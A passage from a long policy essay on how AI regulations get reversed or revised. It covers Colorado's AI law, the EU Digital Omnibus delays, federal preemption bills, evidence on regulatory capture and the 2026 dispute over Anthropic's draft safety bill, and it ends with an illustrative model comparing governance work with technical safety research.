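Unfortunately, the same clause ends the attorney general's yearly reports on enforcement. These start in January 2028, so legislators will receive two before the requirement expires, and none afterwards on how companies behave without the concession. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need four tenths of one employee. With so little staff time, the department may struggle to find violations, and a low count in its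 reports could mean either that companies are obeying the law or that nobody is checking.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect only six days earlier, on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

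The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the Act's general requirements, and to national governments' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act. Euronews (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi, head of a trade body for companies that inspect and certify products, as saying that many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline to name those authorities. Without them, no one could approve the independent inspectors that some AI systems need.

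These delays are evidence that the timetable was wrong, but they provide little evidence about whether the duties are wrong. They also show how a government can undo a law regardless of its merits. A government that dislikes a rule, or merely neglects it, can fail to prepare for it and later cite the lack of preparation as a reason for delay.

The Commission had first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's version resembles the sunrise clause that Dickinson and Frazier recommend, and it would have tied the start to the late standards that caused the delay. Fixed dates are more predictable for companies, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

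Other changes in the Omnibus went in both directions:

- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support such understanding. The European Union cites companies' experience and data on the burden for smaller firms.
- Machinery leaves the main part of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028.
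- From December 2026 the EU bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

Lawmakers added the new ban because "nudification" apps had spread since the Act passed. They tightened a rule where they saw a new harm and loosened others they thought too costly, which is how selective revision should work. The revision took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to the final text, although Kolt and colleagues had expected the Act to be hard to amend.

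Under the AI Act, a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless it later makes significant changes to the design. The European Union confirms that further units of the same model also count as existing systems. The sixteen-month delay therefore gives companies more time to release products that may never have to meet the requirements, even after the duties begin. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

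### Evidence of error or a change of politics

| Measure | Legal form | Time to reversal | Who reversed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | Just under 15 months | A new president | Change of politics |
| Reporting rule for AI developers | Proposed agency rule | About 4 months | The new administration | Change of politics; dropped with the order |
| AI chip diffusion rule | Agency rule | 4 months | The new administration | Predicted costs, after a change of politics |
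| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | State statute | 15 months to the delay, 24 to the replacement | The same governor, with the original sponsors | Predicted costs, plus a court order |
| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | EU statute | 24 months | Parliament and Council | Late standards and authorities |
| Order against two Anthropic models | Export-control order | 19 days | The same administration | Unclear |

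Most of these rules were reversed before anyone could see how they worked. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that Colorado's first law never took effect. Companies never had to meet the chip rule's main requirements or the EU's high-risk duties, and the reporting rule was only a proposal. Because the rules produced no results, nobody can check whether governments removed good rules or bad ones. Both sides of the debate over repeal relied on forecasts, with supporters predicting costs from the rules and opponents predicting harm without them.

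Legal form made a difference, as the longer statistics would suggest. The three Biden measures ended outright within four months of Trump's inauguration, while the two statutes took about two years to change and both survive in some form. The statutes' survival in altered form resembles Howell and Berry's finding that Congress alters federal programmes much more often than it ends them. Six cases are too few to estimate any rate, and they exclude rules that governments have left alone, such as SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's original bans and its duties for general-purpose models, which already apply.

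The distinctions in the table's last column are also sharper than the events justify, because a stated reason can be true without being the main reason for a reversal. Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, after the old one had approved the AI Act, and the new one came under pressure from industry and the American government. Late standards were a real problem, but a Parliament more committed to the Act might have solved it with a shorter delay. In Colorado, the predicted costs may have been accurate, but lawmakers acted on them only after a court had blocked the law.

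### Wasted spending and lost lessons

Late reversals waste the most money because companies that prepared on time have already spent it. The EU acted six days before its deadline, the Commerce Department two days and Colorado 47 days. A company that had ignored each rule until the last week would have avoided nearly all the cost of preparing. This gives managers a reason to wait next time, and if enough of them do, their lack of readiness becomes another argument for postponement.

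The total is hard to estimate, since companies rarely separate the cost of preparing for one law from ordinary legal and engineering work. Some of the spending is still useful. A company that set up notices and human review for Colorado's first law can use them under the second. Colorado no longer requires the company's programme for preventing discrimination, but the programme may still save it money, because people can sue under older discrimination laws. Systems built for Biden's reporting requirements could help a company satisfy an outside auditor under the 2026 accord. Spending on the chip rule's licensing procedures probably has the least remaining value, because those procedures applied to country groups that no longer exist.

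A delay can also lead to a request for another one. In October 2026, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups had asked Colorado's attorney general to revisit the proposed rules for the new law, partly because little time was left before January. The complaint is reasonable, since companies can't comply with details that officials have not settled, and it resembles the one that helped postpone the first law.

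Governments learned more about administering AI rules than about AI. Neither the EU nor Colorado found out whether its original duties would have protected anyone. The EU did find that writing standards takes longer than lawmakers had assumed, and Colorado found that duties to prevent discrimination met much more resistance than duties to disclose and explain.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* why postponement slows this kind of learning. The AI Act's requirements are abstract, so a company has to decide, for example, what test would show that its system is accurate enough. Developers, auditors and standards bodies work this out by trying different answers and arguing about them. The legal duty pushes companies to do that work, and officials later use the companies' experience as evidence for improving the law. Deckenbrunnen and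 colleagues conclude that some legal uncertainty is useful and that settling the rules too early would cut the process short.

Their argument can support either side of the dispute about the Omnibus. Delay gives the standards bodies time to try out their answers before companies face fines, but it also removes much of the pressure on companies to take part. The EU requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision, and these could supply some of the missing evidence. But the companies that volunteer for a sandbox may be better prepared than the ones a regulator most needs to learn about.

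### Federal bans on state laws

A federal law that displaced state AI laws would be the broadest reversal. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise on a five-year version collapsed, and the idea soon returned.

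A House draft of June 2026 would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, Kelley (2026) describes the draft as bipartisan and reports that it would also write existing federal programmes into law. The ban on internet taxes also began with a three-year term, and Congress extended it repeatedly before making it permanent.

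Preemption of this kind deliberately suspends all state laws on its subject, good and bad, without anyone having to show that they have failed. Supporters can reply that fifty sets of rules impose costs that no single state intended, and that a short ban gives Congress time to write a better national law. That reply depends on Congress using the time. If Congress does nothing for three years, states regain their powers, but any harm that the suspended laws would have prevented will already have happened.

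Preemption also removes a source of evidence. On January 1, 2027, rules on automated decisions take effect in both Colorado and California, with what Zweifel-Keegan calls "vastly different thresholds". In a few years researchers may be able to compare the two states with each other and with states that have no such rules, much as British politicians learned about cars by looking at France. The June draft might not preempt those rules, because it concerns the development of AI rather than its use. But the boundary is not obvious, because a law that requires a developer to document a system's limitations, as Colorado's does, affects both.

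A useful law with an expiry date can lapse even when nobody has concluded that it failed. The same draft would extend one such law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, through the 2035 fiscal year, according to GovTech. The act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It had wide support in both parties, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 as the government shut down, and Congress did not revive it until November.

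### Start dates and expiry dates in current bills

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills in September 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three later proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so states could keep revising their own.

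| Proposal | Main feature | What it means for later revision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Leaves states to set and change stricter rules |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release of an advanced model | A later regulator could change how strictly it decides |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start only after 18 months |

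The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth come closest to the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, since a regulator could tighten or relax them as evidence arrived. But the regulator would be an office in the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, so an election could change what counts as too fast without a vote in Congress.

The SAFE AI Act would delay most of its provisions by 18 months, which sensibly gives a new regulator time to hire experts. But the record since 2023 suggests that a rule is most vulnerable between its passage and the day it takes effect, when it has opponents but no results yet. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, the month of the next presidential inauguration. If the reporting duties started at once and the heavier powers came later, the regulator would have some results to show by then.

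Where expiry dates appear in these recent texts, they mostly limit relief from regulation. The June draft puts a three-year term on preemption, and Colorado puts one on the chance to correct a violation without penalty. If legislators do nothing, stricter regulation becomes possible or automatic when the term ends. The usual worry about sunset clauses is the opposite, that a safety rule will lapse. These expiry dates also give the companies that benefit from the relief a reason to seek an extension before each deadline.

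## Evidence on regulatory capture and who gains from revision

An expiry date or a scheduled review returns a rule to the people who can change it, and companies with money at stake will try to influence them. Not all such influence is capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) exclude from capture both good rules that companies helped to write and foolish rules that no company wanted.

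### How companies steer rules

Companies can influence regulation before anyone drafts a bill through agenda-setting, that is, by shaping which problems politicians discuss and which remedies seem normal. A company might hold a workshop for legislators on the risks it considers important, or publish a safety policy that they later use as a starting point. One expert told Wei and colleagues that apparent agreement within the industry was by far the biggest channel of influence. In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI, and all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body (Constantin 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). This may be a good idea, but legislators who prefer something else now have to explain why.

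Once a bill exists, lobbyists try to change its text. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, companies sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold, so that fewer models would face the strictest duties. Changing one definition can exempt a company from a law that otherwise looks intact. Donations help companies get a hearing and can also warn politicians. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

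Companies also know far more about their models than officials do. They can withhold unfavourable facts, publicise flattering ones, or submit more technical material than an agency has time to read. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer.

Staff who move between government and industry take their contacts with them. Wei and colleagues describe how the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Officials who hope for such a job may also treat a potential employer more leniently, even if no one offers them a bribe.

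A rule can favour large companies simply because compliance has fixed costs. An audit that costs $2 million a year takes 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 20 percent for one with $10 million. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, because complying would cost them little and competitors would have to catch up.

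Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names teachers, doctors, lawyers and the media among those whose livelihoods AI threatens and who may want rules that protect them from it.

Repeal is a good remedy for only some of these problems. In the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory, established firms seek strict rules to keep out competitors, and repealing such a rule lets the competitors in. But if companies have used their influence to get a weak rule, or no rule, repeal doesn't help, because the public needs a stronger law. The main exception is a weak federal law that preempts stronger state laws, since repealing it would let states enforce their own again.

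### Interviews, comments and money

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. Experts described agenda-setting as important in 15 interviews, lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10 and control of information in 9. Only four named donations and gifts.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy yet. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Two of those three doubted it mattered. One said AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully, so they weren't trying to create barriers to competition. The other said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason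 is now out of date, and the second applies only to rules that cover the largest models. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews mostly reflect outsiders' views of lobbying.

Companies make similar claims in news coverage. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 articles about the final negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 examples of what they classify as capture. The most common were breaches or contentious readings of existing law, and claims that regulation stifles innovation. This is good evidence that companies try to influence policy, but weaker evidence of capture, because a company that complains about red tape may be right, and a count of complaints can't show that any rule became worse.

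*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments contained less technical evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical evidence, their comments should have contained the most. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture an agency through information. The study doesn't cover private meetings, where companies can still present evidence.

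The earlier research on comments that Tran and colleagues review is divided. Some studies found that businesses and other well-funded commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules. Large computer analyses found at best weak links between what commenters asked for and what the rules ended up containing. Another study, of 854 federal rules, found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-funded groups, apparently to help the rule survive in court.

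The AI industry's political effort has grown quickly. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent under $300,000 on lobbying that year and about $3 million in 2025. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes candidates who favour strict AI rules, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

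These sums show that companies expect political spending to be worthwhile, but not what the spending achieved. They also show that the industry is divided. A legislator who supports an AI safety law may lose one company's money and gain another's, which was rarely true of legislators who opposed the tobacco industry.

### What happens when a rule comes up again

Repeal can end regulatory capture even when the protected companies object, but for American airlines it took four decades. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge, and in forty years it admitted no new major carrier. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much lower fares. That comparison helped persuade Congress to deregulate in 1978, although most large airlines objected, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

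Temporary benefits to industry have often been renewed. Congress created a tax credit for corporate research in 1981 with an expiry date, then extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. It also repeatedly extended temporary bans on taxing internet access and on regulating spaceflight safety. In each case, the people disadvantaged by the policy had much less at stake individually than the companies that benefited. Some of these policies may have been good, but their survival depended heavily on organised supporters.

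The few companies that a safety rule burdens will attend every review, but most of the large public it protects will not. Members of the public who do take part often don't supply what officials find useful. Individuals sent about 80 percent of the more than 10,000 very short comments that Tran and colleagues excluded as unlikely to contain much substance. In a survey they cite, former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

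Frequent reviews make this difference more important. Suppose again that a rule has a 60 percent chance of being good, and that a good rule gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. If the rule were entrenched, it would be worth 2 on average. If public-spirited legislators decide renewals, a good rule might have a 95 percent chance of surviving each review and a bad rule an 80 percent chance. If organised companies decide renewals, and bad rules suit them, those probabilities might be reversed.

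| Number of renewals | Value if renewals favour good rules | Value if renewals favour captured rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 3.3 | −1.1 |

Repeated reviews improve a sound process but make a captured one worse. The rule was worth passing at the start, but after three renewals under the captured process, it does more expected harm than good.

The evidence gives more reason to worry about the right-hand column when a rule restricts a few companies and Congress renews it inside a larger bill. Agencies, by contrast, have to invite comments and defend their reasons in court, and the mixed findings on comments suggest that companies don't simply get what they ask for in that process. Nobody seems to have measured how lobbying around renewal dates affects good and bad rules separately, so this judgement relies more on case histories than it should.

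Companies don't always want rules reopened. One expert in the 2024 interviews said that companies want certainty, so that regulations don't "fluctuate every second". A company that has already paid to comply with a rule may defend it against competitors who want to avoid the same expense. This could protect a good safety rule, but it would also protect a captured one.

### A race against a growing industry

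In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) argues that by the time policymakers know how to regulate AI, companies may be powerful enough to stop them. Policymakers can often learn the best rules only by watching people use AI, but wider use also gives companies more money, employees and customers, and therefore more political power. The formal models of AI adoption leave out this disadvantage of waiting. Callander does not test the theory statistically, but points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

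Whether this justifies early entrenchment depends on the rule. Suppose lawmakers can either entrench a rule now or wait until they know whether it is good. If they wait, they will never pass a bad rule, but they will overcome the industry's opposition to a good one only with probability s. Suppose also that a good rule is worth 10 and a bad one −10. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, a rule with a 60 percent chance of being good is then worth 2 if entrenched now and 6s if they wait.

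| Rule | Value if entrenched now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if s exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% likely to be good, costs 10 if bad | 2 | 6s | 33% |
| 80% likely to be good, costs 10 if bad | 6 | 8s | 75% |
| 60% likely to be good, costs 1 if bad | 5.6 | 6s | 93% |

Lawmakers should hold off on a burdensome restriction that may well be mistaken unless they expect to lose most of their power to act later. Even a small expected loss of power justifies passing a reporting rule now if the rule would do little harm even if it proved useless. The industry's growth is therefore a much stronger reason to make low-burden rules for gathering information hard to repeal than to entrench strict limits.

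As a middle option, lawmakers can pass an ordinary law with no expiry date. Companies would find it harder to end than a law with a sunset clause, because they would have to win a repeal rather than block a renewal. If companies are gaining strength, it is better for a safety rule to stay in force by default.

Early rules carry their own risk of capture, because the companies that are already large will help write them. Callander expects the first successful companies to lobby for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies then have a reason to copy that technology, since the leaders might use their political power against a different approach. The whole industry could commit to whichever method came first, even if a safer or better one existed. An early law that fixed detailed technical standards would make this worse.

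Callander suggests that Congress could create a dedicated AI agency, or clearly assign AI to an existing one, before the industry is strong enough to choose the friendliest regulator. Congress could also keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no single company has all it needs to dominate politics. If companies remain rivals in politics, each has a reason to tell officials what the others would rather hide.

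The agency proposal looks less secure than it did in early 2025. Callander's example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Callander suggests the bureau would have done more good if it had existed before the crisis. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop nearly all their work, although the law that created it remained in force.

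### The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's proposals

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would test the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

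Many safety advocates thought the draft served Anthropic's interests. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock, co-author of the essay on optionality, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would have had to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

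The draft would also have been hard to correct. It would have preempted the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as the FRONTIER Act would have at the time. But it would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so if the rules proved too weak, only Congress could have made them stricter. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, loss of containment and the risks of automating AI research.

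Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the aims of the company's draft bill but accepted some of the criticism. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that the text translated existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. He said that the damage thresholds came from California law and might need revising. He considered the power to halt a model substantial and said that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use it when necessary. He also said that Anthropic would rewrite the preemption language to give states a clearer role, including in setting standards for evaluators.

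Mowshowitz replies that when a mistake could be permanent, the government should be able to stop a model at once and defend the decision afterwards, rather than having to go through a court hearing first. Anthropic had some reason to fear that power, since the administration had forced it to withdraw two models in June. A company can have a selfish reason to want court review and still be right that officials might abuse an emergency power. The draft lacked an equally strong protection against officials who fail to act.

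Anthropic's public position was stronger by the end of November. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with required risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of AI development. He also wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), which would let states go further in most areas. The criticism in October may have contributed to the change. If so, publicity corrected an industry draft within about six weeks, which was possible because the draft had leaked and Congress had not passed it.

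David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. In October he had said that some of the leaked bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026).

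Sacks is right that fixed costs can favour large companies, and how much they do depends on the threshold. At recent growth rates, a threshold set at the frontier would be a hundred times below it in a little over three years, and a startup could then face rules meant for the most powerful systems. Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as California and New York do for their strictest duties, would avoid most of that burden. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and modify, which a higher threshold could exempt.

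Accusations of capture can serve the accuser's interests. The LessWrong post *reverse regulatory capture* uses its title as a name for the tactic of alleging capture in order to oppose regulation. Sacks is a technology investor, and investors in startups gain from lighter rules. His interest doesn't refute the argument about fixed costs, just as Anthropic's commercial interests don't refute its warnings about AI. Some supporters of regulation also worry about letting companies write the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) calls Trump foolish for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

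The two sides also disagree about what should replace a bad rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and says that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from being sued. This weakens the charge of capture, because a company seeking only to protect itself would probably ask for that shield. Some safety advocates think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the plan as a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

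Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Congress will probably return to these proposals in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Sacks fears a threshold that will gradually cover ordinary startups, and critics of the leaked draft fear standards that officials can never raise. Letting an agency update the threshold and the standards would address part of each complaint, but it would also give every affected company a reason to lobby the agency before each update.

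## What reversibility implies for choosing governance or technical work

### Three projects on one scale

Anyone choosing between a campaign for a law and a technical research project has to guess how likely each is to succeed, how much good it would do each year, and for how many years that good would not have happened anyway. A research result may stay true forever, but if another team would have found it five years later, the first team has gained only five years. Research that helps a company sell its models may gain even less, because the company already has reasons to do that research soon.

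Both kinds of work can also prove mistaken. A licensing regime may test for the wrong dangers. A method for detecting deception may miss the kind that matters and give a company false confidence in a dangerous model.

Let p be the chance of success, T the extra years, b the yearly benefit if the work is sound, h the yearly harm if it is mistaken, m the chance that it is mistaken, and c the chance that someone corrects the mistake. If a corrected mistake costs nothing, which is generous, the project's expected value is

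p × T × [(1 − m)b − m(1 − c)h].

The numbers below are pure invention, and the comparison supposes that all three projects cost the same.

| | Transparency law | Broad licensing regime | Technical safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Extra years (T) | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Yearly benefit if sound (b) | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Yearly harm if mistaken (h) | 1 | 20 | 10 |
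| Chance of being mistaken (m) | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of correction (c) | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| **Expected value** | **7.4** | **6.0** | **9.4** |

The technical method comes first, but a change to almost any input can reverse the order.

| Change | Transparency law | Licensing regime | Safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws last only 3 extra years | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Laws last 20 extra years | 18.6 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
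| Another team would find the method in 3 years | 7.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Only half the industry uses the method | 7.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| The licensing regime is 20% likely to be mistaken | 7.4 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Licensing mistakes are 75% likely to be corrected | 7.4 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

If the objection is right that policy doesn't last, the method is worth more than three times as much as either law (first row). Ordinary policies have lasted much longer than that row assumes, though AI rules will probably be more fragile. The transparency law is worth more than the method if it lasts about ten extra years, or if its chance of passing is above 38 percent. Someone who knows the legislature well may be better able to estimate the chance of passing than the number of extra years.

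Ease of repeal matters much more for the licensing regime than for the transparency law. Even if correction were certain, the transparency law's value would rise only from 7.4 to 7.7, because a useless reporting duty does little harm. The licensing regime's value rises by 4 when its chance of correction goes from 25 to 75 percent. But whatever makes a bad regime easier to remove may also shorten the life of a good one. If it cuts the extra years from ten to six, the regime's value falls back to 6.0.

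Better evidence about the risks can strengthen the case for licensing more than easier repeal can. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) explains why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws and similar measures. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a stricter law could easily have created pointless duties and missed the real dangers. By mid-2026 he thought the risks were definite enough to justify compulsory testing of the largest models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a release. This change of view amounts to a lower m for licensing, and halving m puts the licensing regime first in the example. Amodei's company would be subject to the regime, so others should check his judgement that the time is right.

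### If the dangerous period is short

A safety rule needs to last only as long as the danger does. If a rule has a 10 percent chance of repeal each year, it has a 73 percent chance of lasting three years but only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten. People who expect the worst dangers to come and go within a few years therefore have less reason to worry about repeal. They also have less reason to value a technical result for being permanent, since it doesn't need to outlast those dangers.

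This doesn't by itself favour policy. If the danger in the example ends after five years, the method keeps its value of 9.4, while the transparency law falls to 4.7 and the licensing regime to 3.0. A short period of danger removes the value that either kind of work gets from lasting beyond it, and in this example the two laws had more of that value.

The starting date then matters more than the date of repeal. Suppose the danger lasts five years from today. An executive order that takes effect in six months and is revoked by a new president three years later covers three of the five years. A statute that takes three years to pass and another 18 months to take effect covers half a year, even if no one ever repeals it. A research method that takes four years to develop and install would cover one year.

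*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for judging AI governance by what the public can see and challenge, describes the same trade-off between speed and durability, in which executive measures arrive quickly and statutes arrive slowly but last. In Canada, people's means of challenging automated government decisions come from a directive that the executive can amend, while the country's proposed AI statute lapsed in January 2025. The framework also counts the EU's AI Act as durable, but lawmakers postponed its high-risk duties before they began, so people go without those protections during the delay.

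Governance researchers can shorten the wait by drafting rules in advance. Whittlestone recommends preparing blueprints for regulation that is politically impossible today, ready for use if an incident or a surprising new ability revives interest. A new government can't repeal a blueprint that hasn't become law, so this work shares some of the durability that people attribute to technical research. But a blueprint can still go out of date, and interest may never return.

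Few people can say when the dangerous period would end. Amodei wrote in June that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely within a year or two if current trends continued. The danger would continue after that until developers could reliably control such systems or defences against them were good enough. If that takes researchers 20 years, a rule meant for a short emergency would have to stay in force through five presidential elections.

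### Methods that companies won't use unless they must

A safety method reduces the risk only from AI systems whose developers use it. In the worked example, the method loses half its value if only half the industry uses it, and less than half if another team would have found it in three years anyway.

Companies have reasons not to use useful methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals, and that there is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little,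 because part of the gain from a safer model goes to others. On this account, a method that developers must build into the model is more likely to need a rule requiring it than one that the businesses can add later.

Competition can also change what people are willing to risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants raced an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game risk much less than a company's directors do, so the experiment can't show how often real developers would choose unsafe development. But it suggests that a rule covering only the leading companies would miss those with the most reason to take risks.

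*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* goes further and argues that if only cautious companies adopt costly new safeguards, they slow down and reckless companies overtake them. The most powerful systems then end up under less responsible control than if nobody had invented the safeguards.

Whether this happens depends on how much the safeguards slow a company down. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to be the first to build a system that could cause a catastrophe. The risk is 10 percent if the cautious company gets there first and 30 percent if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 20 percent. A new method halves the risk for any company that uses it, but only the cautious company uses it.

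- If the delay lowers the cautious company's chance of being first to 45 percent, the overall risk falls to just under 19 percent.
- If the delay lowers that chance to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 percent.
- If a law makes both companies use the method, and they remain equally likely to be first, the risk falls to 10 percent.

The method does more harm than good only if the cautious company's chance of being first drops below 40 percent. The post acknowledges that its weakest premise may be that cautious companies are slower. Customers may prefer safer suppliers, and a reckless company may lose more time to its own accidents than it saved. The argument is a good reason to make safety methods easier to adopt and to support rules that require them, but not to stop looking for them.

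There is better evidence that companies neglect methods they already know about. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices already in use across the industry would score 59 percent. These ratings measure procedures and may not track danger closely, but closing the gap between 35 and 59 percent requires no new discovery. The post also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who once thought that preventing misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures might remove much of the problem, but he expects companies to have the time or appetite for far fewer of them than he once expected.

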